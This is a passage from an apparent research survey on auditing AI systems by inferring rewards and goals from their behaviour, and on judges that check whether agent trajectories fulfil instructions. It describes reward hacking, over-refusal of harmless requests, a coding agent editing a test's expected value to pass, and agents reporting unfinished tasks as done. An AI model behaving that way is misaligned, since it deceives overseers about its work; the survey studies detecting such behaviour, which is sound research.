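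The classifier's formula requires the action probabilities of the policy in training, so the imitator has to be a model whose probabilities the observer can calculate. The expert can be a person or a closed model. Calculating the probability of a click can be hard because a model may express the click as a pair of coordinates, and hundreds of pairs can fall on the same button, so the observer has to add up their probabilities. If the model reasons in writing before it acts, the observer also has to sum over all the reasoning that could lead to the same action. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes the equivalent sum for written answers as computationally impractical.

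Finally, the policy has to learn reliably from a reward that keeps changing as the classifier improves. An earlier adversarial method, which classified whole trajectories instead of single steps, failed on all but the simplest of Fu and colleagues' imitation tasks. Learning is likely to be harder on long computer tasks. If the policy never gets past the login page, the classifier can identify the policy's behaviour from that failure alone, and the policy gets no useful feedback on the remaining steps.

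### Versions for language models

Several of these needs are easier to meet when a language model is writing text. Sun and van der Schaar note that the next state is the text so far plus one more token, so the effect of each action is known and a new run needs no outside environment. This may be why much of the recent work concerns written reasoning instead of clicks. Most of that work also uses the learned reward to improve a model rather than to inspect one that is already trained.

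Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt AIRL to step-by-step solutions of mathematical, medical and scientific problems, and call the method R-AIRL. A classifier trained to separate expert solutions from the model's own might learn to recognise the expert's writing style, so the positive examples include both the expert solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the same answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions into which the researchers inserted errors.

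The best version of R-AIRL beat ordinary fine-tuning on the expert solutions in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, R-AIRL reached 85.8% accuracy with a reward at the end of each solution, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning. With a reward on every token, accuracy fell to 38.4% because classifier errors made training unstable.

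Fanconi and colleagues also used the reward to choose the best of 16 solutions, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. To test whether the reward could locate errors, they inserted one mistake into a correct solution and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. For Llama 3.1 8B, the sharpest fall was within one token of the mistake 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Their headline figure of 86.1% comes from a looser test, for which chance gives about 56%.

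They used the reward for training, selection and diagnosis, but did not interpret it as what the experts wanted. That interpretation would be partly circular, because the labels are already based on the assumption that the experts were trying to reach their final answers. R-AIRL's classifier also lacks the π term and the division into g and h, so the proof that AIRL recovers the true reward doesn't apply to it.

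Cai and colleagues address a different weakness: as a policy approaches the expert's level, a critic that sees one answer at a time can't reliably classify it as the expert's or the policy's, which makes the reward noisy. Their critic therefore compares an expert answer and a policy answer side by side. It writes out its reasoning, then labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both critic and policy. The critic scores a point for picking the expert's answer, the policy scores a point if the critic picks the policy's answer instead, and each gets part of a point for a tie.

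The next table compares this method, RARO, with the best alternative that learned from the same expert answers without an automatic answer checker. The last row shows results from training with a checker. The models had 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown, a number puzzle, and 7 billion for the other tasks.

| Training method | Countdown accuracy | DeepMath accuracy | Poems preferred to the expert's |
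|---|---|---|---|
| Best alternative without a checker | 40.7% | 49.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| With a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | None available |

GPT-5 judged the poems. In a smaller test on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, replacing the paired comparison with single answers lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 36.9%. Cai and colleagues used the critic to train the policy and to pick the best of several answers. Because the critic only compares one answer with another, it doesn't give each state an absolute reward that an observer could read as a goal. Cai and colleagues leave a more interpretable reward to future work.

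Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, stay closer to maximum-entropy IRL. They collected four solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 coding problems, and learned a reward for each token. To avoid calculating Z, they estimate it from the policy's own solutions and weight each one by

w = exp(R(τ)) ÷ π(τ)

The weight corrects for the difference between the solutions the policy produces and those the current reward function scores highly. A solution gets a large weight if the reward function scores it highly but the policy rarely produces it. The researchers also count the policy's successful solutions as expert ones, which they found made training more stable.

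Adding the learned reward to a check of the final answer raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 38.4% to 41.6% in mathematics and from 35.5% to 39.8% in coding. The learned reward had a tenth of the weight of the final-answer check. Used alone with its parameters frozen, it trained a fresh copy of the model on another set of mathematics problems about as well as an answer checker did. Wu and colleagues also used the learned reward to choose between solutions. Their coding tasks were self-contained problems, and they leave agent tasks to future work.

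In *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, Yang, Lozano and colleagues at IBM (2026) studied agents that diagnose failures in computer systems. These are closer to the software agents that an auditor would want to examine. The researchers had 819 trajectories, many of them unsuccessful, from 12 kinds of incident. They reduced each trajectory to a short description in which the state records the components the agent currently considers faulty and the action is the component it examines next.

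Their method is contrastive, not adversarial. A language model compares each diagnosis with the known cause and scores it, and the scores rank the trajectories. A reward function then learns to give higher-ranked trajectories higher totals, with the probability that trajectory j beats trajectory i given by

P(j beats i) = exp(Rⱼ) ÷ (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

This approach needs neither new runs nor an expert, which are two of AIRL's main requirements. Yang and colleagues used the reward to train a separate policy from the existing records. When an agent investigates a new incident, this policy suggests components to examine, removes unpromising ones or changes their order. In tests on six new incidents, with 15 attempts at each, agents did better with the policy's help than without it. The improvement was not statistically significant when the description identified components only by name. Policies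 trained on the learned reward also ranked above those trained only on whether the final diagnosis was correct.

This reward explains the judge's ranking, so it represents what makes a diagnosis good, not what the agents were trying to achieve. For example, if an agent was trying to finish quickly and gave a careless diagnosis, it would receive a low score. The learned reward function would then assign low values to the agent's choices without showing that it made them to save time.

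### Keeping a set of possible rewards

The methods above each choose a single reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with all reward functions on a fixed scale and discards those that the behaviour contradicts. For each demonstrator, the observer states a limit on how far its performance could fall short of the best possible. Suppose the limit is 3 points. If a demonstrator would earn 8 of a possible 10 points under one reward function and 3 of 10 under another, the observer keeps the first and discards the second. The reward functions kept for every demonstrator form the feasible reward set.

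Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can approach the one that fits an ideal expert even if no demonstrator is close to ideal, provided their strengths together cover enough of the task. They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, using demonstrators who each knew only one. With one demonstrator, the ideal route fell 0.389 short of the best possible under the reward they selected. With 20, the shortfall was 0.043. Under maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

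A set of possible rewards shows how much the evidence leaves open about the goal. However, the set always includes a constant reward, so the observer needs a further rule to select a useful one. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be worse. The observer also has to supply limits on how far each demonstrator falls short. This would be difficult for an auditor, because the limits refer to performance on the true goal, which the auditor is trying to discover. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them gradually.

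They also ran a small test with a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each task was an arithmetic problem requiring a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five artificial demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made a wrong call whenever a problem needed another. On average, the learned model scored a correct chain of calls above one with at most a single error in 70.2% of comparisons. This rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five.

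Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward. It treats frequent behaviour as evidence of what is valuable, and when all five demonstrators were included, four of them misused any given tool. Kim and colleagues scored the learned model directly, without training a policy on it. Their test came closer to reading a reward than the other language-model tests did, but it measured only whether the model preferred correct calls to nearly correct ones, on tasks where the researchers had set the goal.

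## Reward inference as an audit of language models

Most of the language-model methods in the previous section learn a reward to train a better model. An auditor can apply the same mathematics to a model that someone else has already trained. Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model scores the language model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These scores can differ from what people want, for example by favouring long answers. The auditor tries to reconstruct the scores from the answers alone.

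### A reward recovered from detoxified models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on a case where they knew the true reward. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover the reward from pairs of outputs, one non-toxic from the trained model and one toxic from the original. They looked for a weighted sum of the original model's internal features that scored the non-toxic output higher.

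The recovered rewards classified 500 unseen comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues describe this as accuracy in predicting human preferences, but the pairs were already set up to make toxicity the difference to find. The recovered rewards also labelled comments slightly more accurately than the original classifier. This would help in a toxicity filter, but an audit should reproduce the true reward's mistakes too.

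Joselowitz and colleagues compared the rewards from 60 successive training passes. For the smaller model, they show eight rewards that classified text about equally well but distributed their scores differently. Some gave large positive scores to harmless text, while others gave large negative scores to toxic text. They see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits a task. But an auditor can't choose this way and needs to know how probable each candidate is.

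### A probability distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, address this with Bayesian IRL. They give the same prompt to the trained model and to a baseline, usually the same model before RLHF, and call the two outputs o⁺ and o⁻. The reward is linear:

R(o) = θ · φ(o)

where φ(o) is a fixed list of features, obtained by averaging the model's internal representation of the text, and θ is the list of weights that the auditor wants to learn. The prior for each weight is a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on zero. The likelihood comes from the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula for paired comparisons that the IBM researchers used to rank diagnoses, with an added factor α:

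P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × [R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)]))

where α sets how consistently the trained model favours outputs with a higher reward.

Suppose α is 1 and there is only one feature, politeness, whose weight has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On the first prompt, the trained model's output scores 2 points higher for politeness than the baseline's. The likelihood of this pair is 0.88 if the weight is 1, 0.50 if it is 0, and 0.12 if it is −1. Multiplying the prior by these likelihoods shifts the distribution towards positive weights and narrows it. The table shows the exact results for this invented example, including two possible second pairs.

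| Evidence | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| One pair favouring politeness | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Two pairs favouring politeness | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| One pair favouring politeness and one equally against it | 0 | 0.63 |

The exact posterior is too hard to calculate with thousands of features. Bou and colleagues therefore use a variational approximation, which replaces it with a separate bell curve for each weight. They adjust the curves, together called q, to maximise

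E_q[log P(pairs | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term favours curves that explain the pairs, and the second penalises curves that are far from the prior. The researchers split the pairs into five rounds and use each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

They measure the remaining uncertainty by summing the logarithms of the weights' variances. They interpret a steady fall in this sum as shrinking non-identifiability, and a rise as a sign of conflicting pairs or an unsuitable model. But with this likelihood, an exact fit of the bell curves gets narrower in every round, whatever the pairs favour. The last row of the table shows that contradictory pairs can narrow the curve even more than pairs that agree. The steady fall therefore reflects the added data and is not evidence that a linear reward describes the model well.

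For Llama-3.2-1B, the measure fell from −196 with one round of fitting to −897 with five. Spread over the 2,048 features that the model uses to represent text, that fall means the typical weight's variance was only about 29% smaller. The share of pairs that the reward ranked correctly hardly changed, going from 76.0% to 75.2%.

The main results cover toxicity and helpfulness. The second row shows how well the reward classified single texts.

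| Measure | Toxicity, 1B model | Toxicity, 8B model | Helpfulness, 1B model | Helpfulness, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| F1 on single texts | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Some of the misranked pairs probably contained little evidence. Even on high-risk prompts, the smaller baseline models wrote toxic text only 12% to 26% of the time, so many pairs must have consisted of two harmless outputs.

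Bou and colleagues also report that the probabilities are well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.053 for toxicity pairs on the 1B model. That score is too low to fit the accuracy figure. A misranked pair has a probability below one half and therefore a squared error above 0.25, so misranking 24.8% of pairs should produce a Brier score of at least 0.062. The two figures must come from different probabilities, perhaps because the researchers rescaled one set before measuring calibration.

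Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to narrow the candidate rewards faster by focusing on pairs of outputs that the current reward misranks or scores almost equally. Their method requires a larger difference between the two outputs' scores in these pairs. They prove that this requirement shrinks the set of possible rewards, but this doesn't guarantee that the true reward stays in the set. If the true reward scores two outputs equally, requiring a large difference between their scores excludes it.

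### Tests with irrelevant keywords

A model may have learned a shortcut, such as associating a particular word with a good score. To test whether their audit could expose shortcuts, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and compared three ways of identifying the resulting outputs. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random output from a prompt with an inserted keyword above a random output from a prompt without one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

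| Measurement | AUC |
|---|---|
| Toxicity of the output | 0.55–0.58 |
| Average inferred reward | 0.63–0.70 |
| Variance of the inferred reward | 0.86–0.88 |

The variance clearly did best, but it mostly measures how unusual a text is. For a linear reward with a separate distribution for each weight, the variance is Σ σᵢ² × φᵢ(o)², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i. It therefore grows as a text's features move away from the average, which explains its 0.989 correlation with a standard measure of distance from the training texts.

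An auditor can therefore use the variance to identify unfamiliar text, on which the inferred reward shouldn't be trusted. A shortcut that the model learned during RLHF is harder to detect, because outputs that use it would appear among the training pairs and look familiar.

### Retraining a model on the inferred reward

A stricter test is to train the baseline on the inferred reward and check whether it then behaves like the audited model. Joselowitz and colleagues did this with both Pythia models. The smaller baseline had a 12.4% chance of writing toxic text on a standard set of prompts. Training on the true reward reduced this to 6.7%, and training on the recovered reward reduced it to 6.2%. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. This result is weak evidence because even the true reward barely lowered the larger model's toxicity.

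Bou and colleagues found that retraining could reveal faults in a reward. When trained on the reward from the first round, Llama-3.2-1B avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as that of a model trained on the true reward. A reward can therefore rank existing outputs fairly well and still fail when a model is trained to maximize it.

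Passing this test doesn't rule out other rewards. If the true reward also favoured flattery but the test prompts gave the model no chance to flatter anyone, an inferred reward that captured only toxicity would still pass.

### Breaking the reward into features

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, aim to find and repair reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving better answers. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline, then train a scoring network to pick out the trained model's answer. The probability that it picks answer i is

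P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(Rⱼ)

Here the sum covers all five answers. Under the maximum-entropy assumption, the normalising constant and the baseline's probabilities both cancel out of this formula, so the method avoids the impossible sum over all answers. The resulting reward is

R(answer) = log(P_trained ÷ P_baseline) + a constant for each prompt

Suppose the baseline adds a disclaimer to 10% of its answers and the trained model adds one to 40%. Apart from the constant, the reward for adding it is log(0.4 ÷ 0.1), or 1.39, and the reward for omitting it is log(0.6 ÷ 0.9), or −0.41.

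The formula gives a reward to any change, whatever caused it. If training had accidentally made the model worse at spelling, misspelt answers would get a positive reward. A goal that the baseline already pursued equally strongly would not appear in the reconstructed reward. The reward describes how training changed the model, so the auditor still has to judge which changes reflect an objective.

Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between reconstructed and true scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. When they retrained the baseline on the reconstructed rewards, GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's answers over the original trained model's in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean they were equally good. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on paired answers without a separate reward model, copied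 the trained model slightly better (49.6% against 48.1% in the same comparison), so an auditor can reproduce a model's behaviour without having an objective to inspect.

A separate reward is useful because the auditor can take it apart. Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the scorer's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature contributes a definite amount to an answer's reward. The researchers flag a feature as linked to hacking if its average contribution on known hacked answers is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. For example, if restating the question usually adds 0.3 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds an average of 0.9 on hacked answers, it is three standard deviations above normal and is flagged.

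In a test with needlessly long answers, the method flagged 22 features, which the researchers grouped into elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. The next table gives the AUC for identifying hacked answers from the total contribution of the flagged features. The simple rules were specific to each problem, such as using length to detect padding.

| Kind of hacking | Score from the reward used in training | Simple rule | Flagged features |
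|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a synthetic reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Needlessly long answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The abstract claims precision above 90%, but precision averaged over different thresholds was between 78% and 84%.

The most effective repair overall was to subtract the flagged contributions from the reward and retrain the model. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The main limitation is that the auditor needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking. The method can therefore explain a known problem in detail but is less useful for one that nobody has noticed.

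### What an audit of long tool use would need

All of these audits score each answer as a whole, and Bou and colleagues used continuations of only about 20 tokens. Auditing an agent that makes a hundred tool calls raises several further problems.

One difficulty is assigning credit to individual steps. An auditor who compares two complete runs has only one comparison from which to evaluate a hundred decisions. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) learns from pairs of better and worse runs, then derives a reward for each step by comparing models' probabilities for the action taken. Its agents succeeded on 86.5% of tasks on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, also describes StepAgent, which uses IRL to infer step rewards from successful runs. Both methods were designed to train agents rather than audit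 them.

An auditor could divide the trained agent's probability for each action by the baseline's. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) points out that the environment's responses cancel out of this ratio, as they do in Bayes' rule. But in a task with many steps, the ratio measures an advantage, as in adversarial IRL, so a step that is merely useful to the agent could score highly.

The audit would also need features that describe the state of the machine. An auditor can tell that a sentence is toxic by reading it, but the text of a deletion command doesn't show whether the folder mattered or whether the user had approved its removal. Averaging text features over a hundred steps would also obscure the two or three steps that had consequences. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests one way to find useful features, which is to have a language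 model propose 10 to 20 differences between high-reward and low-reward runs. An auditor doesn't know the reward, but could give the model runs from the trained and baseline agents instead.

Those runs have to be comparable, which is easy when each consists of one answer to the same prompt but harder with agents, because they soon reach different states. Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, compared two versions of an agent in a text-based household simulation, one trained on demonstrations and the other trained further by reinforcement learning. By the third action, the two versions differed in how often they had reached a state two steps from success, and by the end, the version with further training had reached such a state about six times as often.

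Liu and Qian therefore restore a state that one agent reached, clone it, and let both agents continue from the same history. They use this to measure ability, but an auditor could use it to collect matched pairs of actions. The choice of baseline would still matter, because if the baseline could barely use tools, most pairs would contrast competent actions with incompetent ones, and the inferred reward would mainly represent competence.

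Even with matched states, the auditor needs to know what the agent believed. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) notes that the same choice can fit different preferences if the agent's beliefs differ. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file may have thought there was a backup.

No published audit seems to combine these parts for long sequences of tool calls. Kim and colleagues learned rewards for chains of up to five calls, but every wrong call in their demonstrations used the same placeholder tool, named "unknown", which is much easier to recognise than a real mistake.

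The closest work on decisions over several steps is by Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They studied three current open models in games lasting one to five rounds, in which players chose how much to contribute to a common fund or take from a shared resource. Their method infers how much a model values its own earnings, its partner's earnings, equality and the environment. It also estimates how the model makes decisions, using the choice rule

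P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full(a) + ω × P_one(a)] + ε ÷ n

where P_full comes from planning to the end of the game, P_one from looking one round ahead, ω is the weight on short-sighted planning, ε is the chance of a random choice and n is the number of actions. Further parameters cover discounting, precision and a tendency to repeat the last action.

This method needs no baseline model, and what it inferred from one game helped predict choices in the others. Preferences inferred from standard economic questionnaires did not consistently predict choices in the games. But each round offered only 11 actions, and the researchers knew the rules and the partner's strategy. An auditor of a browser agent would have to estimate much of this.

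An auditor also can't assume that a preference inferred from one kind of task will predict what a model does in another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) inferred seven models' preferences from choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. These preferences predicted 94.4% of unseen choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Excluding ties, judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better.

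## Critics that judge whether a trajectory fulfils an instruction

A critic judges how well a trajectory fulfils a stated instruction, whereas the methods described so far infer a goal or a reward from behaviour. Developers use critics to measure how often agents succeed, to choose which recordings to train on, and to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. The classifier in adversarial IRL is also a kind of critic, although its standard is an expert's behaviour instead of an instruction. An auditor can use a critic to check whether an agent did what it was told. An observer who doesn't have the instruction could use a critic to test candidate instructions until one fits.

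### Outcome judges, step rewards and value estimates

An outcome judge reads the instruction and the record of a finished run, then labels the run a success or failure. Most are general-purpose language models with a prompt and no special training. Developers can also fine-tune a smaller model on trajectories that people or stronger models have labelled.

A process reward model scores each step instead of the whole run, but its training labels are harder to obtain. *StainFlow* (2026) points out that an action's usefulness may become clear only later, and that a successful run may contain redundant actions. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) describes two common approaches. Some models judge each action alongside a fixed number of neighbouring steps, and one of them was trained on human annotations. Others reward the agent for reaching milestones, which developers can extract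 from successful runs. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) compares the screenshots from before and after each action, and builds its training examples from existing trajectories without new human labels.

A value estimate predicts the final result from a point partway through the run. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, defines it as

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × r(sₖ, aₖ)], summed over the steps k from t onwards

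where sₜ is the history so far, r is a reward that usually arrives only at the end, and γ is the discount factor. The average is over the ways in which this particular agent might continue. To get training targets, Choudhury runs the agent several times on each task, groups the runs that took the same action after the same history, and averages their results. If six out of eight such runs succeed, the target Q̂ is 0.75, ignoring the discount. The critic then learns by minimising

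L = −[Q̂ × log Q + (1 − Q̂) × log(1 − Q)]

which is lowest when its prediction Q equals the target. After three rounds of training the critic and the agent in turn, a model with three billion parameters completed 88.1% of tasks in a text-based household game, up from 64.9%.

Long runs rarely share the same history, so a log seldom shows what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make up for this missing evidence with a simulator of how tools tend to follow one another and a language model's comparisons between the chosen tool and a plausible alternative. They found that at 49% of the points where they could compare two tools, the one the agent's model preferred had the lower success rate. A poor choice of tool therefore may not mean that the agent had a different goal.

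A value of 0.75 depends on the agent as well as the step, because a more capable agent might always succeed from the same point. The estimate can also become unreliable when an agent trains against it. In one of Choudhury's tests, the critic's score kept rising during training while the agent's real success rate fell from 82% to 70%. Choudhury tried to detect the problem by training several critics on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together.

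### Scoring every candidate instruction

An observer could infer a goal by pairing the trajectory with each candidate instruction and choosing the one that the critic scores highest. This is appealing because it requires no model of how the actor behaves. But the critic estimates whether the trajectory fulfils the instruction, and applying Bayes' rule requires the probability of the trajectory if the actor had that goal.

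The difference matters for the coding agent that changed a test's expected value. The edit fulfils "get a passing report". If the old value was wrong, it also fulfils "correct the wrong test", and the critic's score can't separate the two goals. The critic would give an equally high score to "edit a file", which nearly every coding run fulfils. It would give "repair the program" a very low score because the program hasn't changed. But an agent can pursue a goal without achieving it, and "repair the program" still had a probability of about 0.25 after the edit.

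Ranking instructions by how well a run fulfils them favours vague goals and excludes goals that the user or agent tried but failed to achieve. Choosing the most specific instruction that the run fulfils would instead favour overly detailed goals, a problem also seen in Gemini 1.5 Pro's goal descriptions.

The method works better if the candidates are mutually exclusive, as in the AgentHorizon recordings. Lù and colleagues had people write pairs of closely related instructions, record themselves carrying out each one, and then swap the instructions. Reviewers confirmed that each recording failed the swapped instruction. On the harder part of the benchmark, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the record. It accepted 71.8% of recordings with their original instructions and rejected 90.0% with swapped instructions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 80.9%,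 compared with 50% for a judge that always gives the same answer. Qwen 3.6 27B, which received the whole record in a single prompt, accepted 93.8% of recordings with their original instructions but rejected only 61.5% with swapped instructions. On the easier part, both had a balanced accuracy above 92%.

These results suggest that a critic can often distinguish a logo with a triangle from one with a pentagon. They don't help with the test-editing agent, because getting a passing report and correcting a wrong test are compatible goals.

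### Verdicts on web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of critics on web agents. It used 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models, working on tasks from five existing benchmarks. Six experts labelled whether each trajectory succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether the agent repeated actions without making progress. When two experts labelled the same trajectory, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

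Lù and colleagues compared the verdicts of 12 language-model judges with these labels. They did the same for the benchmarks' usual rule-based checks, such as comparing an answer with a stored string. Precision is the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the evaluator accepted. All the judges in the table except NNetNav read the agent's reasoning and actions and a text outline of the final page.

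| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

None of the 12 judges reached a precision of 70%, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The rule-based checks made the opposite mistake and rejected 44% of the successful runs. In one task, the correct answer was Acadia National Park, and the check rejected an agent that gave the name in a full sentence. Such errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, one of the benchmarks, the experts judged that GPT-4o had completed 42.3% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%, but the rules gave Qwen2.5-VL the higher score, 29.5% to GPT-4o's 25.6%.

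Many of the trajectories that the judge wrongly accepted included a mistaken statement by the agent. In one run, the user asked for the item in the second row and second column on a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put one in the shopping cart, but the judge described the cereal as purchased.

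Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tried to reduce such errors with a method called WebJudge, which has three steps:

1. A language model lists the key requirements in the instruction.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5, and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It reaches a verdict from the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

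WebJudge leaves out the agent's final response because Xue and colleagues found that these responses often contained invented claims, which had led an older judge that read them to accept many failed runs. On 300 tasks across 136 live websites, WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with human judgments 85.7% of the time, compared with at most 79.5% for the older methods with the same model.

On the AgentRewardBench trajectories, WebJudge's precision was 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini. Precision was higher with o4-mini partly because it was stricter about what counted as success. It judged the Claude agent successful on 33.3% of WebArena tasks, compared with 55.1% for the experts.

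A test from November 2026 suggests that judges still face the same trade-off between precision and recall. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) ran several language models on 292 of the trajectories, without screenshots, and found precision of 77–89% but recall of only 35–65%. A specialised model with four billion parameters had precision of 65.3% and recall of 88.0%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2025 because the experiment used a different selection of runs. A judge can also raise its precision just by accepting fewer runs, so the results don't show how much of the change comes from better judgement.

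### Failures that look like successes

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, using 1,019 trajectories from websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Agents from four model families had attempted instructions that people wrote and checked, in runs of up to 100 steps. Three annotators read each run in full and agreed unanimously on 75% of the original 1,128. Two senior reviewers examined the rest together and discarded 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 440 successes and 579 failures. Even a correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had not found or checked it in the environment.

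Sun and colleagues gave 27 judges the agent's reasoning and actions for the whole run, plus the last five screenshots. They also chose a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. About 70% of the hard runs were failures, including many false successes, which the agent had reported as completed.

| Judge | All runs: accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Hard runs: accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught |
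|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

On the hard set, Claude Opus 4.8 was about as accurate as a judge that always answers "fail", but it was much more informative because it also accepted most of the successful runs. Its balanced accuracy was 69.7%, against 50% for a constant answer. The precision implied by these rates is more worrying, because only about half of the runs it accepted on the hard set had succeeded, compared with about 86% of all the runs it accepted.

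The hard set is also more difficult than ordinary runs. Sun and colleagues chose cases on which trained people had disagreed and deliberately increased the share of failures. Even on the full set, two annotators working separately initially agreed only 83.3% of the time, less often than the best judges matched the final labels.

Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. Accepting an unfinished task accounted for two-thirds of all errors. The strictest judges more often rejected good work, so Sun and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that accepting unfinished tasks was every judge's leading error. GPT-5.2's rates imply about 119 wrong rejections and 45 wrong acceptances. A strict prompt or model can therefore avoid leniency, but it also rejects good work.

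Changing how the judges were run helped little. More reasoning raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the weakest model tested and 0.4 for the strongest. A majority vote among three top judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, because the three tended to make mistakes on the same runs. Sun and colleagues note that in 99% of cases at least one judge in the pool was right, but a high figure is expected, because a pool that includes both lenient and strict judges will nearly always contain the right answer.

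The two most accurate judges date from April and May 2026. There seem to be no published results on this benchmark for models released since then, so current models may do better on the hard set. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) used the newer GPT-5.6, but for the more detailed task of identifying which part of the instruction each step served and whether the step made progress. The researchers sent hundreds of screenshots, up to 500 megabytes, in a single request, and the other models they tried returned errors.

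### How far verdicts follow the agent's account

To find out what the judges relied on, Sun and colleagues removed or changed one part of the input at a time.

| Change to the input | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the reasoning | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Change which final screenshots the judge sees | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |

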